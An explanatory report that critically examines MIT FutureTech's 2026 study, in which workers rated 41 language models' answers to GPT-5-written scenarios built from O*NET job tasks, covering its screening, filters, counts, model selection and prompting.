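# How MIT FutureTech's 2026 study had workers judge language models on O*NET job tasks

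## What the study asked and the task list it started from

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that produce text in reply to written instructions. To find out how much paid work these models can do, researchers have mostly either made estimates from job descriptions or tested the models on problems with known answers. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, instead gave 41 models short written scenarios drawn from an official US list of job tasks and had people with experience in the relevant occupation score the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means that a manager could accept the answer without edits.

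The nine authors are Matthias Mertens, Adam Kuzee, Brittany Harris, Harry Lyu, Wensu Li, Jonathan Rosenfeld, Meiri Anto, Martin Fleming and Neil Thompson. All belong to MIT FutureTech, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Initiative on the Digital Economy set up together. Mertens is the lead author and Thompson directs the group, according to Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and an unnamed technology company funded the study. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a company whose models were tested helped pay for the grading.

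The study has two versions. The preprint is dated March 2026, went online on 1 April and uses 17,205 ratings, each one worker's score for one model's answer. In the July revision, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) increased the number of ratings to 60,845 and removed the word "preliminary" from the title. Both versions cover the same 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, so the July figures are more precise but no more up to date.

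### Waves and tides

The title contrasts two ways AI could progress. In a crashing wave, AI ability surges on a small set of tasks, and the people who do them see models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, ability grows more continuously across a broad range of tasks at once. In conversation with Murray, Mertens compared it to standing on a beach, where in a wave "a few people suddenly get knocked over", while a tide rises around everyone.

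To make the metaphor measurable, Mertens and colleagues plot how often models succeed against task duration, meaning the time a person would need for the task. Duration is on a logarithmic scale, so each step multiplies the time by the same factor. A steep downward curve indicates a wave, and a flat one indicates a tide. The two are ends of a continuum, with no fixed slope dividing them.

An argument that the July revision takes from earlier research explains why a steep curve should mean sudden change. Long tasks consist of many steps that depend on one another, and one bad mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task 37% of the time and a thousand-step task almost never. If its error rate falls to one in a thousand, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% on ten-step tasks, from 37%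 to 90% on hundred-step tasks and from almost zero to 37% on thousand-step tasks. As models improve in this way, the largest gains shift to longer tasks. If the curve is flat, a better model gains some points on both ten-minute and three-day tasks.

The steep curve that Mertens and colleagues referred to came from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In 2025, METR studied 170 research and software-engineering tasks and found that success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. The MIT group, not METR, named this pattern a "crashing wave". The MIT group found a much flatter curve on its own, wider set of tasks and concluded that progress looks more like a tide.

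This definition concerns the shape of progress and doesn't specify its speed. A flat curve that climbs fast is still a tide, and the researchers wrote in April that such a tide could be quite disruptive. The coverage left out much of this. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) told readers that AI would not replace workers "en masse", but a curve of success against task length can't support a claim about hiring and firing.

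The definition also sorts tasks only by length. If models suddenly became good at both simple and complicated tax returns, the overall curve would hardly steepen, even though tax preparers would experience a wave. Mertens and colleagues partly address this by fitting separate curves for broad groups of occupations, and in July they also compared the gains from newer models within each group. But a group such as Business and Financial Operations is still much broader than a single trade.

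### O*NET and its task statements

To make a claim about progress across work in general, Mertens and colleagues needed a broad list of work. They took theirs from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database in which the US Department of Labor describes what people in the country's occupations do and what skills, knowledge and training they need. Job seekers use it to explore careers, public agencies to decide which training to fund, and employers to make staffing decisions. O*NET replaced an older government reference work, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Federal law requires the Secretary of Labor to maintain a national system of labour-market information, and the department calls O*NET its primary means of collecting data on skills for that system.

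O*NET sorts occupations into nested groups. In its *Occupational Listings*, chief sustainability officers come under chief executives, chief executives under top executives, and top executives under management. The study calls the top-level groups job families. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) counted 23 such groups in the federal classification. One is military, and O*NET has no detailed data on military occupations, which leaves the 22 job families in the study. Of the 1,016 occupational titles in the current scheme, 923 have detailed data.

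O*NET lists task statements for each of those occupations, usually a sentence each. Its *Waiters and Waitresses* page, for instance, includes "Collect payments from customers", with an importance score of 97 out of 100. Another statement for the same occupation, "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", is among the study's examples. In this report, an O*NET task means one such statement.

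The first task statements came from the old Dictionary. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) describes an early field test in which the developers took 7 to 30 critical tasks from the Dictionary for each of 80 occupations, then asked people in those jobs to rate the tasks and add any that were missing. The later surveys work in much the same way. A contractor samples businesses likely to employ people in a given occupation, then draws a random sample of the workers in them. Each worker marks which tasks on the occupation's list are relevant and rates those for frequency on a seven-point scale and importance on a five-point scale. Where workers are few or hard to reach, the programme asks supervisors, trainers and other experts instead. When the department last applied to continue the survey, the programme had done this for about a quarter of occupations and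 expected the share to reach 40% by early 2027 because fewer businesses and workers were responding.

O*NET uses these answers to sort the statements into two classes. Its *Task Statements* page for release 29.2, which the study used, defines a core task as one with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental. The file has 18,796 rows, and Mertens and colleagues report starting from 18,786 tasks. These counts are close enough to show that the study included supplemental tasks as well as core ones. A task that few people in a job think important could therefore count as much as one central to the job.

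Analysts draft new task statements from workers' write-in suggestions, research on new technology and information from professional associations, according to O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how language-processing software now does some of the reviewing. Workers then rate the drafts in a later survey. Many changes are slight. For one management occupation, analysts proposed changing "Plan, administer, and control budgets" to "Plan, create, and manage budgets". O*NET's current *Task Statements* file, from release 31.0, has 18,838 rows, only 42 more than the release the study used.

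Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, object that O*NET's data change infrequently and rest on small survey samples. O*NET's own files partly support these objections. The sample rows in its explanation of the task file, all from one engineering occupation, show 20 respondents per statement. In its list of proposed statements for release 29.2, "Conduct employee safety training" is still dated July 2011.

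Because O*NET is updated slowly, it will miss new work, including work created by AI, and nobody can tell from the list alone whether models would do better or worse on that work. But O*NET covers a far wider range of work than any hand-picked set of test problems, and people who know the jobs have at least reviewed its task statements. Other researchers have also used the list to estimate how much work AI could affect, which makes it easier to compare results.

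A more serious problem is that each task gets one entry on the list, however many hours workers spend on it. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, and occupations average about 20 tasks regardless of how many people they employ. An activity common to many jobs can also appear repeatedly in slightly different words. A 60% success rate across O*NET tasks therefore doesn't mean that models can do 60% of anyone's weekly work.

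### The steps and the counts

The statements are also far too bare to hand to a model. The one about restaurant checks gives no prices, no tax rate and no number of guests. Most of the procedure consists of turning such sentences into something that a model can answer and a worker can judge:

1. **Screen.** GPT-4, an OpenAI model, picked out the O*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time.
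2. **Write scenarios.** GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote six task instances for each, a task instance being a concrete scenario of about 150 words or fewer.
3. **Collect answers.** The 41 models answered the task instances, all from the same prompt.
4. **Recruit workers.** The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to find US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation.
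5. **Rate.** Each worker scored five models' answers to a task instance and estimated how long a person would need for it.
6. **Clean.** The researchers threw out careless, implausible and contradictory responses.
7. **Estimate.** They calculated success rates, meaning the share of ratings at 7 or above, and fitted curves that relate success to task duration and to the models' release dates.

Each stage has its own count, and readers can easily mistake the large counts from the early stages for the amount of evidence at the final stage.

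| | April preprint | July revision |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks at the start | 18,786 | 18,786 |
| O*NET tasks left after screening | 11,768 | 11,768 |
| O*NET tasks in the survey pool | 11,536 | 11,536 |
| O*NET tasks analysed | just over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings analysed | 17,205 | 60,845 |

The survey pool is the set of tasks that had usable scenarios and that workers could be asked about. In April the researchers had usable ratings for little more than a quarter of it. Axios nonetheless reported 11,500 tasks alongside 17,000 AI outputs, as if workers had judged one or two answers for every task in the pool. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, an article for MIT's own Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives "more than 3,000" tasks in one passage and "over 11,000" in another. The researchers were partly responsible for this confusion, because their April text describes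 survey data "on more than 11,000 labor market tasks" when they were still working towards that number and had analysed far fewer.

The study's 17,205 ratings came from at most 3,441 workers, because each worker who judged a task instance gave five ratings, one for each of five models. The number of workers is lower if anyone judged more than one task instance. Ninzaverse's newsletter *MIT studied 3,000 work tasks* mistakes ratings for people when it credits the study with more than 17,000 "real workers". Five scores from one person carry less information than five scores from five people, because they all reflect the same person's strictness and mood.

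The July revision extended the analysis to 57.6% of the pool, with 12,078 task instances. Its counts are slightly inconsistent. It gives the pool as 11,536 tasks in some sentences and 11,538 in others, and its breakdown (1,313 tasks with one task instance, 5,335 with two) adds up to 11,983 task instances, 95 short of the total. These discrepancies are under 1%, too small to change the results. The ratings come from a first round of collection that began on 22 September 2025 and ran into July 2026. The researchers still aim for two rated task instances for every task in the pool.

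## Selecting the tasks and writing the test scenarios

Mertens and colleagues used language models for most of the work of turning O*NET's task statements into a test. GPT-4 screened the 18,786 statements for tasks on which a text-only model would save more than 10% of a worker's time, and kept 11,768 (62.6%). GPT-5 then failed to produce enough usable scenarios for 232 of these, which left a survey pool of 11,536 tasks with six task instances each, or 69,216 in all. The researchers built this pool once and used it for both the April and July versions of the study, so these counts are the same in both.

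### Screening for text work

The screen was meant to remove tasks that a text-only model can't do, such as repairing an engine, so that workers wouldn't waste time grading its attempts. For each task, the researchers gave GPT-4 the occupation's title, the O*NET statement and a long set of instructions. They asked it to estimate how much sooner a worker of average skill, with a laptop and the usual software, would finish the task using the most powerful language model than without AI. The estimate covered the whole task from planning to delivery and assumed equal quality, meaning that an outside expert couldn't tell whether the worker had used AI. GPT-4 could take into account products likely to reach the market within 12 to 24 months.

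GPT-4 had to choose one of five bands, for which the researchers supplied examples:

| Time saved | Examples given to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | Surgery, hands-on equipment repair, physical therapy |
| More than 10%, up to 25% | Scientific experiments, with AI helping to document the protocol |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | First drafts of reports that an expert has to finish |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | Standard documentation, code for common functions |
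| More than 75% | Drafting emails, summarising documents |

It repeated the estimate for a text model connected to other software, such as a database, and for a model that also handles images, audio and video. The researchers used neither of these estimates and kept every task whose text-only estimate was above the lowest band. That choice fits the test, since the models would later return only text. It also excludes tasks that AI could speed up only by looking at photographs or operating a program. The researchers don't report how many such tasks there were.

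They also don't report comparing GPT-4's estimates with estimates from any other source. The April preprint describes GPT-4 as "the most advanced OpenAI model at the time", but the instructions mention GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as an example of a model that handles images. Either the researchers used "GPT-4" as a loose label, or they used an older model when a newer one was available.

GPT-5's filters and then the workers could catch a task that GPT-4 had wrongly let in, but nobody looked again at the tasks GPT-4 rejected. Showing workers a random sample of those 7,018 tasks would reveal how often GPT-4 rejected one wrongly, and would cost little compared with the survey itself.

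The 10% threshold is low compared with the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues required in a well-known earlier estimate of how far AI could affect jobs. The lower threshold brings in jobs that involve some writing but consist mainly of other activities, which gives a much broader picture of work. But it also means that the "vast majority" of the tasks kept are only partly text-based, as Mertens and colleagues write in the July revision. If AI saves a worker nine minutes out of an hour, the task passes the screen and counts as much as drafting an email, even though a written answer may cover only a small part of the hour-long task.

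Comparing success rates across GPT-4's bands would be an easy way to check how much the low threshold matters. If models succeeded about as often on tasks in the 10–25% band as on those above 75%, the threshold would be harmless. The researchers have the bands but haven't published success rates for each.

They do publish the share of tasks kept in each job family. It runs from 18% in construction to 94% in computing. Set beside the success rates, the shares show a striking pattern:

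| Job family | O*NET tasks kept | Success rate, April | Success rate, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 94% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 93% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| Management | 91% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| Legal | 85% | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Sales | 77% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Healthcare Practitioners | 62% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Personal Care and Service | 50% | 68.9% | 65.5% |
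| Food Preparation and Serving | 37% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Installation, Maintenance and Repair | 29% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Production | 26% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| Construction and Extraction | 18% | 71.0% | 68.4% |

Models did best in the job families where the screen removed the largest share of tasks. In July, each of the eleven families with the smallest share of tasks kept had a higher success rate than any of the other eleven. The paperwork of a manual job may be easier than that of a law firm, or workers in manual jobs may grade written answers more generously. The scenarios in those jobs may also ask for a description of the work, which is easier to produce than the work itself. The 68% success rate for construction measures how models do on text drawn from fewer than a fifth of construction's tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is better at building than at law.

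The same caution applies to the overall result. In both versions, models succeed on 60% of ratings. If every task that GPT-4 screened out counted as a failure, that figure would fall to roughly 38%. Mertens and colleagues limit their conclusions to text-based work.

### How GPT-5 wrote the scenarios

The researchers gave GPT-5 the occupation and the O*NET statement and told it to write a scenario as someone who does that job. They set a maximum of 150 words, mainly so that the people who read the scenarios later would have less to read. Each scenario had to describe a single coherent situation and include calculations, code or measurements only where the task needed them. A good answer had to fit on three pages. The difficulty had to suit an experienced worker, without requiring more education than people in the occupation usually have. For manual jobs, the researchers asked for plain language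 and warned against anything that resembled an exam.

However, the instructions required GPT-5 to write situations from ordinary working life that also tested "advanced knowledge and practical expertise", and these requirements can conflict. A scenario can meet both by combining several complications, as GPT-5's did for the O*NET task of preparing restaurant bills. The till has just failed, and a waiter has to write out three bills by hand for a table of five. Food and alcohol carry different taxes, starters are half price before six o'clock, the manager has given away a plate of nachos, two of the bills share a portion of calamari, and one guest has a gift card. Workers estimated the time at five minutes. Few tables are this complicated, so for routine tasks like this one, the scenarios may well be harder than the actual work and the models' success rates too low.

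Scenarios had to be free of harmful, dangerous or illegal content and keep a "positive nature", which may also have narrowed their range. Police officers, criminal lawyers and social workers routinely deal with violence and abuse, and GPT-5 may have left such cases out of the scenarios for these jobs.

One example in the April preprint is the O*NET task "Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel", which workers estimated would take four hours. GPT-5 wrote a scenario for it that calls for 10 to 12 slides on a software project in its fifth month of nine. The scenario includes the budget, the milestones, the defect rate and a list of risks. The customer refuses to move the launch date, so the answer has to recommend what to cut.

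One of the longer tasks, from staff training, is "Devise programs to develop executive potential among employees in lower-level positions". In the test scenario, a manufacturer with 1,200 employees wants a nine-month leadership programme for 20 to 30 people across two sites and three shifts. The budget is $150,000, the workforce has a union, and nobody may spend more than 10% of their time away from the job. The answer has to cover how to select participants, what to teach them, how to involve their managers and how to measure the results. Workers estimated this would take a person a week.

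### Three filters and no stated cut-off

GPT-5 then checked each scenario in three ways, with separate instructions for each. One check removed scenarios that call for more than text. Describing a sunset passes, but recording a song or sending an email fails. The researchers explained in their notes to GPT-5 that a model can draft an email but can't send it.

A scenario failed another filter if it referred to material needed for the answer, such as a report or a set of figures, but didn't include it. GPT-5 was allowed to assume that the model answering could draw on its training or search online, so facts available on the web didn't count as missing. But Mertens and colleagues don't mention giving any of the 41 models a search tool. Some scenarios may therefore have passed because the facts they left out were online, then gone to models that couldn't search for them.

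The remaining filter measured coverage, or how much of the original O*NET task a scenario represents. GPT-5 chose from six ranges (0–10%, 10–25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, 75–90% and 90–100%), and the researchers told it to mark scenarios down heavily when they replace action with planning or writing. In one of their examples, the O*NET task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress, but the scenario asks for a written procedure for helping clients eat, so it scores 0–10%. A scenario that asks a technical writer to draft a user manual scores 90–100% when the O*NET task is to write manuals.

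This filter is the study's best safeguard against testing the wrong thing. Mertens and colleagues say that a scenario had to represent a "meaningful portion" of the task, but neither version of the paper gives the range a scenario needed to pass, so the filter's strictness is unknown. The scenarios would represent most of each task if the cutoff was 50%, but might represent very little if it was 10%.

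The coverage rule seems to have been lenient, for two reasons. First, only 232 of 11,768 tasks (2%) dropped out after the filters. A strict rule would probably have excluded more, since the vast majority of the tasks are only partly text. Second, the preprint includes an example scenario that GPT-5 wrote for the O*NET task "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class". It describes a student with dyslexia whose literary essay is due tomorrow, and asks the tutor to outline exactly how to run a 30-minute video call. Outlining a session is different from tutoring, much as writing a procedure is different from helping someone eat, yet this scenario was kept.

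When a scenario failed GPT-5's own filters, GPT-5 wrote a new one and checked again, up to ten times per task. Retrying helps keep tasks for which the first draft was merely careless, but it also makes the filters more likely to approve a bad scenario by mistake. Suppose a task has no suitable text version and the filters wrongly approve 10% of the scenarios written for it. After ten attempts, any one of the six places has a 65% chance of holding a bad scenario, and all six fill up about 8% of the time. If the filters are wrong 30% of the time, all six fill up 84% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. In practice, a filter that misjudges one scenario will probably misjudge others for the same task, which makes a full set of bad ones more likely when errors are rare. Publishing the number of attempts and the coverage range for each scenario would let readers check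 whether success rates are higher where coverage is low.

None of the filters checked for contradictions within a scenario. In the slide deck scenario, the project is 62% complete against a plan of 68%, a ratio of 0.91. But its schedule performance index, which compares work done with work planned, is given as 0.87. There may be an explanation, such as a different way of weighting the work, but a careful project manager would still ask about the difference, which the models had no way to do.

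### What a self-contained scenario leaves out

Each scenario must contain everything needed to answer it, so forty-one models can attempt the same problem and a worker can judge the answers without opening any files. But collecting information is often a large part of a job. In the same scenario about slides, one system shows the project as 65% complete while the finance department shows 58%, and the model must explain the difference. A real project manager would find out how each figure was calculated. The model can only offer a plausible reason, which the worker has to grade on whether it sounds right.

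Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios can't represent work that involves opening and editing files, using software or holding a conversation over several turns, and that the design excludes some aspects of work altogether. They also point out that a firm wanting to use AI would have to supply the information that the scenarios include, and that this may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. So AI could have a high success rate on these scenarios and still be of little use in a workplace where the facts are scattered among colleagues and old spreadsheets.

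The self-contained format is also in tension with the coverage filter. The researchers told GPT-5 to consider whether the full O*NET task includes gathering data. A scenario that supplies more facts is less likely to fail for missing information, but it leaves less of that gathering to be done.

How much the format distorts the test depends on the task. For the restaurant bill, the written answer is nearly the finished work. The same is true of an example added in the July revision, in which a hotel manager has to draw up a weekend rota within 760 hours of labour while one lift is out of order and two cleaners have called in sick. The slide deck is further from finished work, because the models could return only the text of the slides. In another of the July examples, the O*NET task is to train people to use computer systems, but the model only has to design a training session, so nobody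 is trained. A worker could fairly rate the plan as usable without edits, but that rating would be little evidence of whether AI can train people.

The format may also affect the study's central finding, that success falls only slightly as tasks get longer. A steep fall would come from the many dependent steps in long tasks, but the scenarios compress long and short tasks to about the same size. The scenario for the five-minute restaurant bill is roughly 140 words long and the one for the one-week leadership programme is roughly 130, and the models had to keep every answer within 700 words. A person would spend that week interviewing managers, negotiating with the union and revising drafts, whereas the model is given the programme's main requirements and writes a page or so. If many long tasks lose their dependent steps like this, one would expect a flat curve even if models would fail at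 the full-length work.

In the July revision, Mertens and colleagues argue that the length limit probably makes the curve steeper, not flatter. If long tasks need long answers, a limit should lower models' scores most on those tasks, so the curve is flat despite the limit. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, which suggests that the limit seldom mattered. Their argument holds if workers marked answers down for being too thin, but not if they accepted a good outline as a complete response, which would be reasonable when the scenario ends by asking the model to describe its approach. The researchers could test this by giving models some of the longest tasks in full, with files to read and people to question, and comparing the results with those for the 130-word versions.

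### When the author also takes the test

GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, screened them for quality, and was also one of the 41 models tested on them. GPT-5 with extended thinking, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were tested too. A language model may have an advantage on a test it wrote, and researchers have been trying to measure whether it does since 2025.

Much of the advantage that researchers have found for models on tests they wrote themselves comes from things the MIT study avoids. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. They compared each model's score, relative to the average model's, on its own test and on one written by people. On their own tests, models gained about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language. Most of the gain, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language, came from wrong answers in the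 answer key. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to give the same wrong answer on the test, which is then marked correct, but the MIT scenarios have no answer key. Topic and writing style, which could still matter in the MIT study, had much smaller effects, at about 2% each in mathematics and under 1% each in language.

A model can also gain an advantage when it grades the answers, because models often prefer their own writing. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated this effect from the effect of writing the test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages for translation and used an independent program to score the results. Each model tended to rank higher on its own passages when it wrote in languages it knows less well, such as Bemba and Aymara. Its phrasing in those languages was repetitive, and it translated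 that phrasing better than its rivals did. The advantage nearly vanished when the models wrote in English.

That is reassuring for the MIT study, which was conducted in English and graded by people. The same paper's experiment with open-ended questions, which are closer to the MIT scenarios, is less reassuring. In English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but in a ranking of three, GPT-4.1 placed itself about a fifth of a place higher than the other two models placed it. Each model also graded the answers, so the preference may have nothing to do with who wrote the questions.

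Work from 2026 mostly finds that models have no general advantage on tests written by their own family. *DevBench* (2026) compares programming problems written by models from three companies and reports no systematic favouritism. The models ranked nearly the same whoever wrote the problems. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for software version numbers, no model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did significantly worse. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had four families of models write tests in which the task is to spot what is wrong with a text, and none of the four came top on its own tests. This last result doesn't rule out an advantage, since a family can gain from writing a test and still not come top.

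Averages can also hide large effects on single models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models operate software tools, models did only half a percentage point better on average on tasks from their own family, but GPT-5.4-mini did 28 points better and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18 points worse. In *RankJudge* (2026), models judge conversations written by a model. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other models' ranks hardly changed.

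Only one of these experiments involves GPT-5. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 had to find the relevant items in a collection of data and use them to solve a problem. Its search accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 when GPT-5-mini had written the data, 0.88 when GPT-4.1 had and 0.56 when Claude Sonnet 4 had. No other model took this version of the test, so Claude's data may have been harder for every model. GPT-5 solved 30% of the problems built on GPT-5-mini's data and 26% of those built on Claude's, a difference of two problems out of 53.

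These results make a large bias in the MIT study unlikely but don't rule out one for GPT-5. A bias for GPT-5 would have little effect on the average over 41 models. It could have more effect on the estimate of how fast AI is improving, because the GPT-5 family is among the newest models in the study. In July, the researchers counted ten models as frontier models, meaning the best available, for the third quarter of 2025, and three of them belong to that family. If those three gained five percentage points from familiar scenarios, the average for that quarter would rise by 1.5 points, assuming an equal number of ratings per model. Frontier models improved by 8 to 10 points a year, so the trend would remain. A gain of 28 points, like the largest in *DynamicMCPBench*, would add 8.4 points, about as much as a year's progress. The researchers could rule this out by estimating the trend again without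 the GPT-5 family, but they haven't reported doing so.

Scenarios written by a language model may be easier for all models. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Many of the new questions were valid by the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the questions people had written. If the same holds for job scenarios, every success rate in the MIT study is somewhat too high, and leaving out GPT-5 wouldn't correct this. The filters may add to the effect, because GPT-5 removed scenarios it classified as incomplete and kept those a language model could interpret. Reading tests are very different from job tasks involving hotel rotas, though, and nobody has written a matching set of scenarios by hand for the O*NET tasks.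 Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same models a few hundred scenarios written by people who do the jobs.

### The workers' check on the scenarios

As the main safeguard against bad scenarios, workers had to confirm that a scenario was realistic and represented the O*NET task before they rated any answers. If a worker said no, the researchers removed the scenario for everyone and supplied another of the six. They needed so many spares because GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, and the workers were the first people in the process with experience of the jobs. No task ran out of scenarios, but the researchers don't report how often workers rejected one. The rejection rate would be the most direct measure of how accurately GPT-5 represented the work.

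The check is good at catching scenarios that could never happen, but less suited to catching problems of coverage and difficulty. A tutor may agree that the student with the late essay is typical without considering that outlining a session doesn't include teaching it. A realistic scenario may be easier than the average case. The researchers also left the question about representativeness out of an early pilot, which supplied 5.8% of the April data and 1.6% of the July data. It would have been more informative to ask workers what percentage of the real task a perfect answer would complete. The researchers could then have compared the workers' percentages with GPT-5's estimate of coverage for the same scenario.

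## Choosing the 41 models and collecting their answers

Mertens and colleagues took answers to the scenarios from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 21 are proprietary, which means that customers can use them only through a service the company controls, and 20 are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. OpenAI made 12 of the models, Meta seven, Anthropic and Alibaba six each, and Google five. The other five come from DeepSeek, IBM and Mistral. The April and July versions of the study list the same models in the same five groups:

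| Group | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Big | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek V3 |
| Medium | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium | Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B |
| Small | Claude Haiku 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini | Qwen 3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
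| Wild cards | o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 with thinking, GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek R1, QwQ 32B, Granite 3.3 2B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Old | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Qwen 2 7B, Qwen 2 72B |

The table adds up to 41 models, but a footnote in the April preprint that sorts them by size and age names only 40. It leaves out GPT-5 with thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. The researchers probably forgot to list it but kept its ratings, because the preprint's comparisons of large and small models use all 17,205 ratings. In July, Mertens and colleagues added it to the lists. They also moved Mistral Medium from the older models to the newer ones, presumably because Mistral has released more than one model under that name.

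### What the groups were for

The groups covered a mix of sizes, ages and licences. Big models are the most capable and the most expensive to run. Medium models are less capable but cheaper, and small ones suit jobs where speed and price matter most, such as summarising thousands of documents. The wild cards are models that don't fit the size groups, mainly ones trained to reason step by step and some very small ones. The researchers also included old models, which newer releases have largely replaced, to compare generations.

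Each worker saw answers from only five of the 41 models. The researchers don't explain in either version of the paper how they picked the five for a given task instance. They may have drawn one from each of the five model groups, as the title of the July appendix, "Model groups for sampling during data collection", suggests, but that appendix explains only how they chose models for the study.

The published counts show that the models weren't drawn quite evenly. In July, Mertens and colleagues counted 20 of the models as frontier models in at least one quarter. Those 20 make up 48.8% of the pool but received 31,596 of the 60,845 ratings, or 51.9%. That is about 1,900 more than an even draw would give them, too many to be chance. Drawing one model at random from each group would give them 48.9%, so that wouldn't explain the surplus either. The uneven draw probably has little effect on the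 overall success rate, but the 60% figure isn't exactly a plain average over the 41 models.

On average, each model had about 420 ratings in April and 1,480 in July. Sampling error alone would give a typical model's success rate a margin of about ±5 percentage points in April and ±2.5 in July. If models were drawn evenly, any two would have answered the same scenario for the same worker only about 150 times in July. Most comparisons between models therefore rest on different scenarios and workers, which is fine for large groups of models but makes a ranking of individual ones unreliable.

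### Separating size from release date

A newer model may do better because its developers found better training methods or because they made it bigger. To tell these apart, the researchers needed old and new models of similar size, and large and small models of similar age. They counted a model as large if it has more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and as new if it came out in 2025. The July lists give this breakdown:

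| | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 14 |
| Small | 10 | 11 |

More than half of the new models are large, compared with just over a third of the old ones, so in a simple comparison of new with old, some of the benefit of size would appear to come from release date. The researchers can estimate the two effects together because the pool has several models in every cell. This matters for their main claim because they find that newer models gain about equally on short and long tasks, while larger ones gain mostly on short tasks.

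Release dates are public, but the sizes are partly guesswork because companies often don't disclose how many parameters their proprietary models have. Mertens and colleagues count some models as large because they are "undisclosed but frontier-class". They count o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small without giving a reason. Of the eight models in the medium group, they count five as large and three as small.

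Even when a model's size is known, it can be misleading. The researchers classified models by their total parameters, but some models use only a fraction of these for each piece of text they process. GPT-OSS 120B therefore counts as large although it uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, while Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all 70 billion, counts as small. The finding about newer models is better supported than the one about larger models.

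### One prompt for every model

The researchers gave every model the same instructions. They told each one that it worked in the relevant occupation and was responsible for the O*NET task, then gave it the scenario. They asked for a professional tone, a clear structure with headings or lists, and no more than 700 words. The whole answer had to be in HTML, the code behind web pages, presumably so that the survey site could display headings and tables.

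Layout seems to have affected how useful the answers were. The July revision includes a good and a bad answer for the hotel rota. The good one has a table for each day, with names, shifts and hours, and its hours add up to the stated total of 514. The bad one has entries such as "6 staff (8 AM – 6 PM)" and no sum of the hours to support its claim that the rota stays within the 760-hour budget. A manager would care about this difference, so it is reasonable for the ratings to reflect it. But some of the weaker models may also have lost points for broken HTML, and the researchers don't report how often that happened.

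Mertens and colleagues left all other settings at their defaults. They explain that they wanted differences in ratings to come from the models and not from the effort put into each prompt. Tuning prompts for 41 models across hundreds of occupations would also be a huge job, and critics could still object that one model had received more attention than another.

The drawback is that the same prompt can suit some models better than others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The best prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the models' ranking on five of the seven. Smaller open models gained the most, and o3 Mini, a model trained to reason before answering, gained less.

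If the same holds for workplace scenarios, the MIT study underestimates most models, especially older and smaller ones. Some of the progress it measures between 2024 and 2025 would then come from newer models handling plain prompts better. That still helps a worker who types a quick request, but it matters less to a company that has already refined its prompts. The size of the effect here is unknown, because benchmark questions with a single right answer are unlike workplace tasks such as writing a hotel rota.

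### No tools and no second attempt

The models answered in a single turn and, as far as the researchers report, had no tools and no chance to revise. Many companies instead use models as agents, which work through a series of steps, use tools and check the results.

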